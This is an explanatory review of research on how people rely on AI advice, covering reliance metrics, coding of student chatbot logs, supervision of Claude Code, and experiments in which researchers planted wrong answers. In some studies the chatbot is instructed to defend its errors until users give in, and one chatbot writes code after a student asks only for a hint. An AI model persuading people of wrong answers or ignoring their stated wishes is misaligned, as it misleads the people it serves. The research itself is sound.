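The person in the first column made 14 avoidable mistakes. In six she gave up a right answer for a wrong one, which is over-reliance, and in eight she rejected good advice, which is under-reliance. These counts don't make it obvious whether she should accept more advice or less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, complain that studies often find a similar contradiction. A team does worse than its AI, which suggests that people rely on it too little, yet most of the loss in performance comes from accepting wrong advice.

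They resolve it by separating how much people rely on the AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. They define the *reliance level* as the probability that someone takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and they compare the person's results with three reference points. The *rational baseline* is the result of always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better. The *rational benchmark* is the result of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the information in each case to choose between the two answers. The third reference point is the result of an ideal decision-maker who must accept the AI's answer as often as the real person did but can choose the best cases for doing so.

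In the 100-question example, the baseline is 80. If the information in each question reveals who is right, the benchmark is 92. The person accepted the AI's answer in 30 of 44 disagreements, a reliance level of 68%. An ideal decision-maker with the same quota would accept 30 of the AI's 32 useful corrections and reject everything else:

48 + 30 + 12 = 90

The person's shortfall of 14 points therefore has two parts. She loses 2 points (92 − 90) because she accepted the AI's advice slightly too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. She loses the other 12 (90 − 78) because she accepted it in the wrong cases, which they call *discrimination loss*. To compare experiments, they divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 12 points, which gives about .17 and 1. Advising her to trust the AI more or less in general would address only the reliance loss.

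Measuring the losses in points also keeps harmless deviations from looking serious. If the person and the AI were both guessing, any reliance level would give the same poor result, so calling one level too high would be pointless.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. People did accept too much advice, but this reduced their performance very little, and nearly all of their loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal decision-maker would hardly have improved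 on it, so the participants had almost no chance of complementary performance, whatever explanations they saw.

The third, by Fogliato and colleagues, tests the judge-advisor design. Some participants saw the AI's advice only after predicting whether a defendant would be re-arrested, and others saw it immediately. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first apparently helped people accept a more suitable amount of advice, but didn't help them choose which advice to accept.

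The weak point is the benchmark, because researchers can't observe what an ideal reader would have concluded when every case is a different text. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by picking the best choice for each case after the outcome is known, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases and picking the best choice for each group. Their main results use the upper limit, which relies on hindsight and so counts some bad luck as poor discrimination, but they report that the lower limit supported the same conclusions. The method also covers only choices between two answers, so it doesn't apply to someone who settles on 140 kg.

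*Beyond AI advice* (2026) draws a similar distinction using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Its model separates a person's general tendency to take advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Taking more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can make them worse when the person is more accurate.

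### Sensible decisions and lucky ones

RAIR and RSR are forms of *outcome-graded reliance*, in which researchers judge each decision afterwards by whether the advice was right. Fok and Weld have two objections. The first is that people can't know whether they relied appropriately until the result is in. For example, a patient who follows the best doctor in the world and has bad luck has not made a bad decision.

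Their other objection is that identical decisions can get opposite grades. Suppose two people with the same details apply for a loan, and an AI predicts that both will repay. A bank officer accepts both predictions, but one borrower defaults. Under this scoring, the officer relied appropriately in one case and over-relied in the other, though there was no way to tell the applicants apart.

Fok and Weld propose *strategy-graded reliance* instead. A person relies appropriately if they accept the advice when they should expect the AI to outperform them, and reject it otherwise. In Fok and Weld's example, a person is right 60% of the time on a task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who accepts the AI's answer has decided well, even in the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong.

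Someone who knows only their own track record and the AI's should always follow the better one, but that can never produce complementary performance. Someone who also knows when the AI tends to fail can do better. For example, Fok and Weld note that experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The direction of the advice can also help. If an AI rarely raises false alarms but misses some real problems, it makes sense to accept its alarms and check the cases it passes. An explanation can help too, though Fok and Weld argue that it rarely does unless it lets the person verify the answer.

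Grading by outcome and grading by strategy can give opposite results on the 100 questions. A person who knows only that she gets 60 right and the AI 80 should accept every AI answer. Her RAIR would be 1 and her RSR 0, so by outcome she over-relied in all 12 cases in which she had been right. By strategy she made no mistake, and she would score 80, two more than the person who held firm half the time. Schemmer and colleagues recognise that if all errors were random, people should follow whichever party is better on average. They distinguish random errors, which people can't learn to spot, from systematic ones, which they can.

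Fok and Weld's other example concerns two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but it explains its answers so well that both can always tell when it is right. They accept its answer in those cases and otherwise solve the problem themselves. Their expected accuracy is

Avery: .10 + .90 × .80 = .82

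Blake: .10 + .90 × .50 = .55

Avery and Blake both have almost perfect outcome-graded reliance, but Avery gets far more right because Avery is better at sorting images. This is a good reason not to treat a reliance score as a measure of results, but a weaker objection to it as a measure of reliance, since the two use the AI equally well.

Fok and Weld advise researchers to use strategy-graded reliance or to drop the term "appropriate reliance" and measure how well the team performs. Performance is easier to measure and is usually what people care about, but it doesn't show how the team achieved it. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that is right 70% of the time and two hypothetical kinds of explanation, each of which raises people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one, people accept only 30% of the AI's answers, all of them right. With the other, they accept 90% and wrongly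 reject the other 10%. The first group needs to accept more answers, and the second needs to learn which ones to question. A designer who saw only the 60% accuracy would not know which problem to fix.

Strategy-graded reliance avoids penalising people for bad luck, but researchers must then decide what a person could reasonably have expected. Guo and colleagues offer a way to calculate this, though their ideal decision-maker knows how accurate both the person and the AI are. Schemmer and colleagues didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, so it would be harsh to call a participant's strategy poor for misjudging it. Fok and Weld acknowledge that even a sensible strategy can lead to bad results if the person is wrong about who is more accurate.

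### What researchers measure in practice

The 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed differ in which of these measures they use. Ten take what the review calls the traditional view, counting any final answer that follows wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The remaining two assess whether the technology dominates the person's judgement, for better or worse, and also classify cases of initial agreement.

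These choices can change a result greatly. In the 100-question example, the person ended up with the AI's wrong answer 14 times, including eight questions that she and the AI had both got wrong from the start. On the traditional view, she over-relied on 14 of the AI's 20 errors, or 70%. Schemmer and colleagues' ratio gives 6 out of 12, or 50%. An appendix to the review divides by all initial disagreements, which gives 6 out of 44, or 14%. Readers therefore can't compare over-reliance rates without checking their denominators. The appendix also swaps the numerator and denominator in the weight of advice, so the person who moved from 100 kg to 140 kg would score 2.5 instead of 0.4.

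The most common measure was plain accuracy, used in 16 studies. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance, so researchers have paid less attention to the harm of ignoring good advice. Twenty of the studies used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their experience, and seven used a simulated AI. Such participants may have less reason than a doctor or loan officer to check advice, and less knowledge to check it with. Most of the studies also measured reliance on separate decisions, which shows little about how reliance develops as someone gets to know a system.

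Nearly all of these measures also assume a fixed right answer, as Raees and Papangelis note. To calculate a RAIR for a long chatbot reply, researchers would first have to decide what counts as one piece of advice and what the user would have written without it.

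## Reading reliance from chats and edits

When a task has no single right answer, researchers can still look at what people ask a chatbot for and what they do with the reply. In *RelianceScope*, Jin, Yoo and colleagues (2026) developed a way to code records of both for students solving problems with a chatbot. They treat the work as a loop of *help-seeking*, where the student asks the chatbot for something, and *response-use*, where she does something with its reply. She can leave the thinking to the chatbot at either step.

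### Nine patterns

Researchers code each chat in *interaction segments*. A segment is a run of consecutive messages about one piece of knowledge, such as how to filter a list, together with the student's related edits to her work. It can be a single question and reply or a long series of follow-ups. Researchers give each segment one grade for help-seeking and one for response-use.

| Grade | Help-seeking | Response-use |
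|---|---|---|
| Passive | Shows only that she needs help, for example by pasting in the instructions | Takes the reply as it is: pastes it, retypes it, or reads it and moves on |
| Active | Specifies what help she needs, for example by asking what a function does | Analyses the reply: fixes an error it points out, customises its code or asks what it means |
| Constructive | Specifies how the help should come: a hint, an example or a check of her own hypothesis | Adapts the reply: experiments with it or builds something of her own from it |

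Grading each of the two steps at three levels gives nine patterns, from passive–passive to constructive–constructive. The main advantage over a single score is that mixed patterns can be recorded. A student who pastes in the instructions but writes her own code from the reply is passive–constructive, whereas thoughtless use on the scale by Hou and colleagues combines pasting in the task with copying out the answer.

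Jin and colleagues also classify the knowledge in each segment. It is *acquired* if a test beforehand showed that the student already had it, and *undeveloped* if not. It is *focal* if the lesson is meant to teach it, and *supporting* if the student only needs it to finish the activity. In a statistics lesson that uses the programming language Python, the meaning of a p-value is focal and Python is supporting. Copying a line of Python may do little harm, but copying the interpretation of the p-value would defeat the purpose of the lesson.

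### Coding an exchange by hand

Suppose Chloe, on a web programming course, is building a page that lists the canteen's unsold meals. She pastes an instruction from the exercise into a chatbot, which replies with a line of code that uses the filter() function. She asks what filter() does, pastes the line into her page and renames its variables. Then, without further help, she writes a second filter for meals under £3.

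All of this concerns filtering a list, so it is one segment. Chloe's help-seeking was passive when she pasted in the instruction and active when she asked about filter(). Coders record the least reliant grade in a segment, so her help-seeking counts as active. Her response-use includes pasting (passive), renaming (active) and writing a new filter (constructive), so it counts as constructive. If the course is teaching filters and she got the test question about them wrong, the knowledge is focal and undeveloped.

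Next she wants a button that switches the filter on. She asks for a hint and tells the chatbot not to write the code. It writes the code anyway, and she pastes it in. The button involves a new piece of knowledge, so this is a new segment, and it is constructive–passive. Researchers would think she had become less reliant if they graded only her questions, and more reliant if they graded only her edits.

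The coding can overstate or understate engagement. Chloe's first segment would still have been coded active–constructive if she had pasted in five more lines of filter code without reading them. If she had read a reply, thought hard about it and moved on, her response-use would have been coded passive. Coders reduce the second kind of error by checking neighbouring segments, where a follow-up question may show that she had taken the reply in.

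### What 79 students did

Jin and colleagues tried the method in a university web programming course. Students had 20 minutes to build a to-do list app in six steps, with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The 79 students in the final data produced 1,362 messages and 2,708 code edits, which made up 427 segments.

The most reliant pattern, passive–passive, accounted for 44% of the segments. Only 46 segments, or 11%, involved the crudest version, in which students pasted in the instructions and then pasted the reply into their code. In another 46% of segments, the grades for the two steps differed. In the remaining 10% or so, students were active at both steps or constructive at both.

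More engaged questions tended to go with more engaged use of the replies, but the association was weak (a Somers' D of .092, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Jin and colleagues suggest that specific questions get smaller answers, which are easier to work with. One student asked separately how to add to a list, create an object and define a method, then put the pieces together herself. Students who asked broad questions often got complete code, which they could paste more easily than they could understand it.

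Students relied on the chatbot in similar ways whether or not they already had the focal knowledge. Jin and colleagues find this worrying, because students could have shifted effort from what they knew to what they didn't. The evidence is limited, since the researchers used a single multiple-choice question to judge whether a student had each piece of knowledge, and failing to find a difference doesn't show there is none. Students did behave differently when the knowledge was only supporting.

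The students took the same ten-question test before and after the activity, and the researchers used the number of segments in each pattern to predict the second score. The model also included the total number of segments, which is the sum of the nine counts, so only comparisons between patterns are meaningful. Replacing one active–passive segment with a passive–constructive one was associated with a second score about one point higher. This suggests that what students do with a reply matters more for learning than how well they ask. Jin and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence. The average second score was 9 out of 10, which left little room for any pattern to make a difference.

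### Leaving the coding to a language model

Coding 427 segments by hand is slow, so Jin and colleagues tested whether language models could do it. They scored the models with F1, which combines *precision* (the share of segments labelled passive that really were) and *recall* (the share of passive segments that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best F1 scores for detecting passive behaviour were .807 for help-seeking and .760 for response-use, both from Google's Gemini 3 models. These scores are less impressive given how common passive behaviour was. At least 44% of segments were passive at each step, so a program that labelled every segment passive would have a recall of 1, a precision of at least .44 and an F1 of at least .61.

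Across all three grades, the best models matched the human label on help-seeking for 72% of the 150 test segments, compared with 84% agreement among the human coders. On response-use, the models matched 63% of the labels, and the coders agreed 72% of the time. Automatic coding at this level could help a teacher see how a large class uses a chatbot, but it is too unreliable for judging one student on one exchange.

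This approach also needs a record of edits, which a conversation about a career or a business plan may not produce. Holstein, Diener and Spitzer (2025), in *From Consumption to Collaboration*, propose judging such conversations from the messages alone. They first ask whether the person is exploring new possibilities or refining an existing idea, which they call exploiting. They then classify the person's engagement as constructive or detrimental. The three signs of constructive engagement are follow-up questions that build on earlier replies, details of the person's own situation, and criticism of the AI's suggestions.

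The researchers demonstrate the framework only on a sample dialogue they designed about a market analysis tool. GPT-4o labelled four of the seven prompts exploratory and five constructive; some received both labels. It labelled "Just tell me what the best freemium pricing strategy is" detrimental exploitation. The framework has not yet been tested on real users, and calling a prompt "detrimental" assumes a harm that nobody has measured. Someone who had spent a week comparing pricing strategies might type the same sentence to get a second opinion.

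### Behaviour that goes with accepted errors

These two methods rate how engaged people seem, but not whether they accept mistakes. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) connected the two by planting errors in a chatbot's replies. Their 77 participants ranked items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the summary and the trip, a participant's over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that ended up in the finished work. For the ranking, it was how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it.

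A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used a program to group similar ones. They then looked for groups that came mainly from people with high or low over-reliance scores, and found five differences in behaviour.

| Task | Low over-reliance | High over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
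| Trip | Pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes editing the text afterwards | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing |
| Summary and trip | Read the task page carefully at the start | Did not show this pattern |
| Ranking | Read the chatbot's reply, then ranked the items independently | Went back to the reply for each item, switching pages three or four times in ten seconds |
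| Summary | Placed the cursor precisely and changed particular words | Scrolled quickly to an obvious place and copied or pasted a long block |
| Ranking | Did not show this pattern | Paused for a long time on the task page, then wrote and rewrote a message to the chatbot |

Pasting is linked to over-reliance partly because of how over-reliance is scored. If a reply contains errors, people who paste more of it will usually keep more of the errors, however carefully they think. Whether people read the task first is more informative, because they do so before there is anything to copy. Some people with low over-reliance scores reported that they already had a rough outline or an idea of what they wanted to write.

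The nine people in the last row questioned the chatbot's replies, with messages such as "But there is no air on the moon?", but tended to adopt its ranking eventually. One wrote that the chatbot "convinced me" after they had discussed their disagreement. The researchers had instructed it to stick to its errors and justify them, so further questions produced only more arguments for the wrong answer. Jin and colleagues would probably grade such questions as active response-use. People can therefore engage with a chatbot and still over-rely on it if they never consult anything else.

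The five behaviours are not yet a reliable test for over-reliance. None of them distinguished high from low scorers in all three tasks. Of the 54 groups that passed the researchers' consistency checks, 36 had no clear link with high or low scores. Each person had only one score per task, which the researchers applied to every stretch of the recording, so the data can't show when someone began to over-rely. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, and some may have pasted because they were short of time. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

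### Questioning the answer in everyday chats

People in these studies knew that researchers were recording them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied conversations that people had for their own purposes and later shared publicly or had agreed to contribute to research. From 98,007 conversations, they extracted 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of these pairs, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation, and the user's message engaged with it.

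A language model sorted these messages into three kinds. *Checking* is asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?". *Challenging* is disputing the answer or proposing a correction. *Accepting* is carrying on without doing either. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers and accepted the rest.

Conversations varied widely around that average. Among those with at least five such exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. This tenth included 14% of conversations seeking technical help and 12% of those seeking information, but 5% of those seeking help with writing. In technical work, users often find out quickly that an answer has failed, which may explain part of the difference.

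Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one. Most of this association disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, so it largely reflects differences between conversations rather than one challenge leading to another. It isn't possible to tell from the data whether those differences come from the person, the topic or an AI that keeps making mistakes.

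The researchers didn't know which answers were right, so the 71% of answers that users accepted can't be taken as a measure of over-reliance. Users may also have checked some of these answers elsewhere before replying. The study also leaves out the last answer in a conversation if the user never replied to it. The user may have used that answer, or given up on the chatbot because of it.

The classification has been only partly tested. One person reviewed 200 messages that the model had labelled as checking and agreed with 89% of the labels, then reviewed 200 labelled as challenging and agreed with 92%. Nobody measured how many sceptical messages the model had missed.

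### Approving and interrupting coding agents

A coding agent edits files and runs commands as well as answering questions, so its users also decide how closely to supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how closely users supervised the company's agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

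Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the figures are averages over everyone with similar experience, so they don't show that the people who stopped approving actions were the ones who interrupted more. People who found the agent useful were also more likely to reach 750 sessions, so part of the trend may reflect which users stayed rather than changes in how they worked.

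Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. When Anthropic had its Claude model sort the reasons, it found that users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

Approvals are even harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so approving them may have been correct, but a log records the same click whether or not the user read the request. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people examine them much more closely than individual actions. These figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic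 made automatic review of actions the default for most individual and team subscriptions. Users who don't approve actions by hand now may have just kept the default setting.

Counting approvals also misses decisions that users make in their instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model read the transcripts and judged who had made each decision. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Someone who approves every action may therefore have handed over the coding while keeping control of the goal.

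### Thoughts and checks that leave no trace

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate three things that studies often treat as one: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and letting it affect a decision. They also distinguish trying to check from succeeding. Logs are best at recording an answer's effect on a decision, as text that a person copied or code that she kept. They record suspicion only if she types it, and a check only if she makes it where the software can record it. Liu and colleagues, for example, could detect that participants had left the chatbot's page, but their two logs covered only that page and the task page.

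Logs can also miss reliance on AI. Jin and colleagues removed 11 records because students had copied code from elsewhere, presumably another chatbot. These students may have been among the most reliant in the class, but researchers who read only the course chatbot's messages could have mistaken them for the most independent.

Asking people what they are thinking can change what they do, which limits its use for filling these gaps. When Liu and colleagues had people think aloud in pilot tests, those without supervision stopped talking and those under supervision found the task more demanding. The researchers therefore asked about strategies only after each task, and some of the answers were vague. Asking about satisfaction doesn't fill the gaps either. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people enjoyed searching with a language model more than with a traditional search engine,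 even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

There is little evidence on whether logs and self-reports agree. In the study by Jin and colleagues, the grades for help-seeking and response-use were not significantly associated with students' ratings of their own motivation, confidence or *metacognition* (monitoring and managing one's own thinking). The students were rating their approach to learning in general, so the result doesn't show that they misreport how they use AI.

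In the survey after the activity, only 2 of 91 students said they had no particular strategy for using the chatbot, and most described limiting their use of it. Yet passive–passive was by far the most common pattern in the logs. Both can be true, because a student may use the chatbot for only a few steps and copy whatever it gives her. Seventeen students had trouble working out what to ask or how to ask it, including several who wanted to rely on the chatbot less but couldn't find a wording that would stop it from giving away the answer.

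## Experiments with planted wrong answers

In an experiment, researchers can make the AI wrong on purpose and choose at random when people get a wrong answer, which they can't do with a log of ordinary chats. If people then do worse than they would have without advice, the advice must be the cause.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026) recorded their predictions before running the three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which had 1,372 participants in total. Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In a similar question, a sandwich and an apple cost £2.20 together, the sandwich costs £2 more than the apple, and the task is to find the price of the apple. The tempting answer is 20p, but the correct answer is 10p, because if the apple cost 20p, the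 sandwich alone would cost £2.20.

A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside each question, and people could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

In Study 1, 121 people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. The 238 people with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. These two averages include the questions on which people never opened the chatbot, nearly half of the total. When they did open it, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

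Press reports put the share of people who follow wrong AI answers at about 80% or about 73%. Both figures come from this paper; the higher one is from Study 1, and the lower one (73.2%) pools all the studies, including one in which some people had a reason to be careful. Both count only the cases in which someone opened the chatbot and it was wrong. In Study 1, people opened the chatbot on 52.8% of the questions where it was set to give a wrong answer, and they followed the answer in 79.8% of those cases, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such questions.

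People followed the wrong answer in 80% of the cases where they opened the chatbot, but it misled them less often than that. They gave no answer of their own before opening it, and many people make the planted error unaided. A comparison with the group that had no chatbot gives a rough idea of the harm. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all questions, and people opened the chatbot for 52.8% of them. If the advice had no effect when the chatbot stayed closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when people opened it (14.3 / 0.528). So in 100 such cases, people followed the wrong answer 80 times, but they would probably have been wrong anyway in about 53 of those.

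People with the chatbot also did slightly better overall than people without it, averaging about 51% across right and wrong advice, compared with 45.8%. At these rates, a chatbot would need to be right on only 36% of questions to raise people's scores. If it were right on 95%, people would score about 69%. These projections assume that people would use a better or worse chatbot in the same way, but they show how much the harm depends on the error rate, which the researchers chose.

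### Surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave call what they observed *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny, so that it replaces their own reasoning. Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3" outside the brain, and argue that people who surrender let it replace deliberation.

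Shaw and Nave contrast surrender with cognitive offloading, a term they use more narrowly than Risko and Gilbert do. In this narrower sense, people who offload hand over part of a task for a reason and keep thinking about the result, as they might with a calculator. Shaw and Nave also say that surrender can be rational, because deferring to a system with a better record can be the best choice.

The researchers measured surrender and offloading in cases where someone had opened the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted following the wrong answer as surrender (73.2% of cases), and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading (19.7%). In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the question wrong.

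The definition is about how people think, but the measure is based only on their answers. Someone who studied the chatbot's explanation for two minutes and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, and someone who ignored the reply and worked out the price of the apple alone would count as having offloaded. The 73.2% is therefore a good measure of how often people accepted wrong answers, but only an upper limit on how often they did so without thinking. Nearly every study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed also measured reliance, but few measured whether people had doubted or checked the answer.

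### Time pressure, payment and feedback

Study 2 gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. Everyone had the chatbot except on one randomly placed question, which served as the comparison. On that question, 46.9% of people without a time limit were right, compared with 32.6% of those with one. Under time pressure, people who opened the chatbot at least twice were right 12.1% of the time when it was wrong and 71.3% of the time when it was right, so a reliable chatbot can more than make up for a shortage of time.

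People under time pressure followed wrong answers about as often (72.3%) as people with unlimited time (74.6%). But when Shaw and Nave pooled the studies, they found that time pressure shifted people from offloading to surrender, mostly because fewer of those who rejected the wrong answer found the right one.

In Study 3, 238 of 450 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong and not only more cautious.

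| Share of questions answered correctly | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, control group | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback also made people much better at answering the questions without AI, as the table shows. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by about 19 points compared with working alone, and lowered the control group's by about 12. The difference may be chance, because each person answered only one question without the chatbot, but there is no sign that wrong advice became less harmful. Some of the extra rejections probably came from people working harder on every question, not from closer attention to the chatbot. The same people received both the payment and the feedback, so it is unclear which of them helped.

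### The disappearance of "I don't know"

People can avoid some errors by admitting that they don't know, but the participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments had little reason to do so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people still admit this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

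The researchers asked about details that people seldom write about online, so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up answers. In Study 1a, participants could ask the model directly, and it failed to respond about a tenth of the time. In the later studies, the AI's answer was one of three that the researchers had saved for each question. Participants chose whether to see the AI's answer in every study except Study 4, where it appeared automatically. Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

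| Study | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

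"I don't know" answers almost disappeared in every study, with the largest drop in Study 1b, from 44% to 3%. Without payment, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% on average. Study 2 also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, the average rating was 29.6 among people without the AI and 75.9 among people with it.

The AI group got fewer questions right, so some people must have given wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as replacing "I don't know" with errors. However, the scoring exaggerates how much knowledge they gave up. One question asked what vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and the researchers accepted "a car" as correct. People without the AI could score with that safe guess, but copying the AI's "Fiat 500" earned no credit. One of the AI's three saved answers about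 a cartoon turtle, "green", also happened to count as correct. Someone who copied every saved answer would therefore average about 6%, not far below the 9.2% that people with the AI achieved.

Payment only slightly restored people's willingness to say "I don't know" when they had the AI. In Study 3, it raised the rate among people with the AI from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among people who were paid but had no AI. Payment raised the rate by a similar number of percentage points with and without the AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken its effect.

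Payment had a larger effect on accuracy, narrowing the gap between people with and without the AI from about 18 points to about 13. In Study 3, people with a financial stake asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for people without one. In Study 4, everyone saw the advice, but payment still raised accuracy from 7% to 14%, so people must also have rejected advice they had seen. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere. Looking them up is unlikely to be the main explanation for the improvement, because payment did not improve accuracy in Studies 3 and 4 among people without the AI, who could have looked things up just as easily.

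Even with money at stake, participants in Study 3 did worse by relying on the AI. Under the payment rules, the average participant would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI, compared with about 3 cents without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that the threshold stays the same and people become more confident in the answer. Under the payment rules, answering makes sense whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. People with a financial stake reported an average confidence of 37.7 without the AI and 73.5 with it. If those ratings were sincere, the mistake was believing the AI, and answering was sensible given that confidence. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate trust in the AI from a lower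 threshold.

### Doctors with flawed advice

Professionals have more knowledge to help them spot an error, and more reason to look for one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. "Automation bias" is an older term for relying too much on automated advice. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

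The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources, and about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors received its recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Other doctors, who didn't know which group each participant was in, then graded the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The diagnosis that participants named as most likely was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

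These averages cover all six cases, although only three had flawed recommendations. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. This is strong evidence that errors in AI advice can mislead trained doctors who are free to ignore it. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It also can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

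### When following the AI was reasonable

Marcoccia and colleagues designed their study to answer a natural objection to all these experiments, which is that deferring to an AI is often rational. They argue that because their AI was nearly always wrong, participants who followed it can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool.

That doesn't follow if reliance is graded by strategy, because participants didn't know how bad the AI was. When the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, the models got most of them right, though all three got the vehicle wrong. A participant who was used to such chatbots and had no idea what colour the turtle was had good reason to accept the AI's answer. The experiments show how readily people follow an AI they have no particular reason to doubt, but they don't show that people would follow one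 they knew to be unreliable. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

Deference is also easy to defend on the reasoning questions, at least if people had no way to check the answers. Accepting every answer from Shaw and Nave's chatbot would have given a score of about 50%, slightly better than the 45.8% that people managed alone. Even someone who knew that it was wrong half the time would have done no worse, on average, by always following it. This was not true of the people given payment and feedback, who got 64.2% right by themselves.

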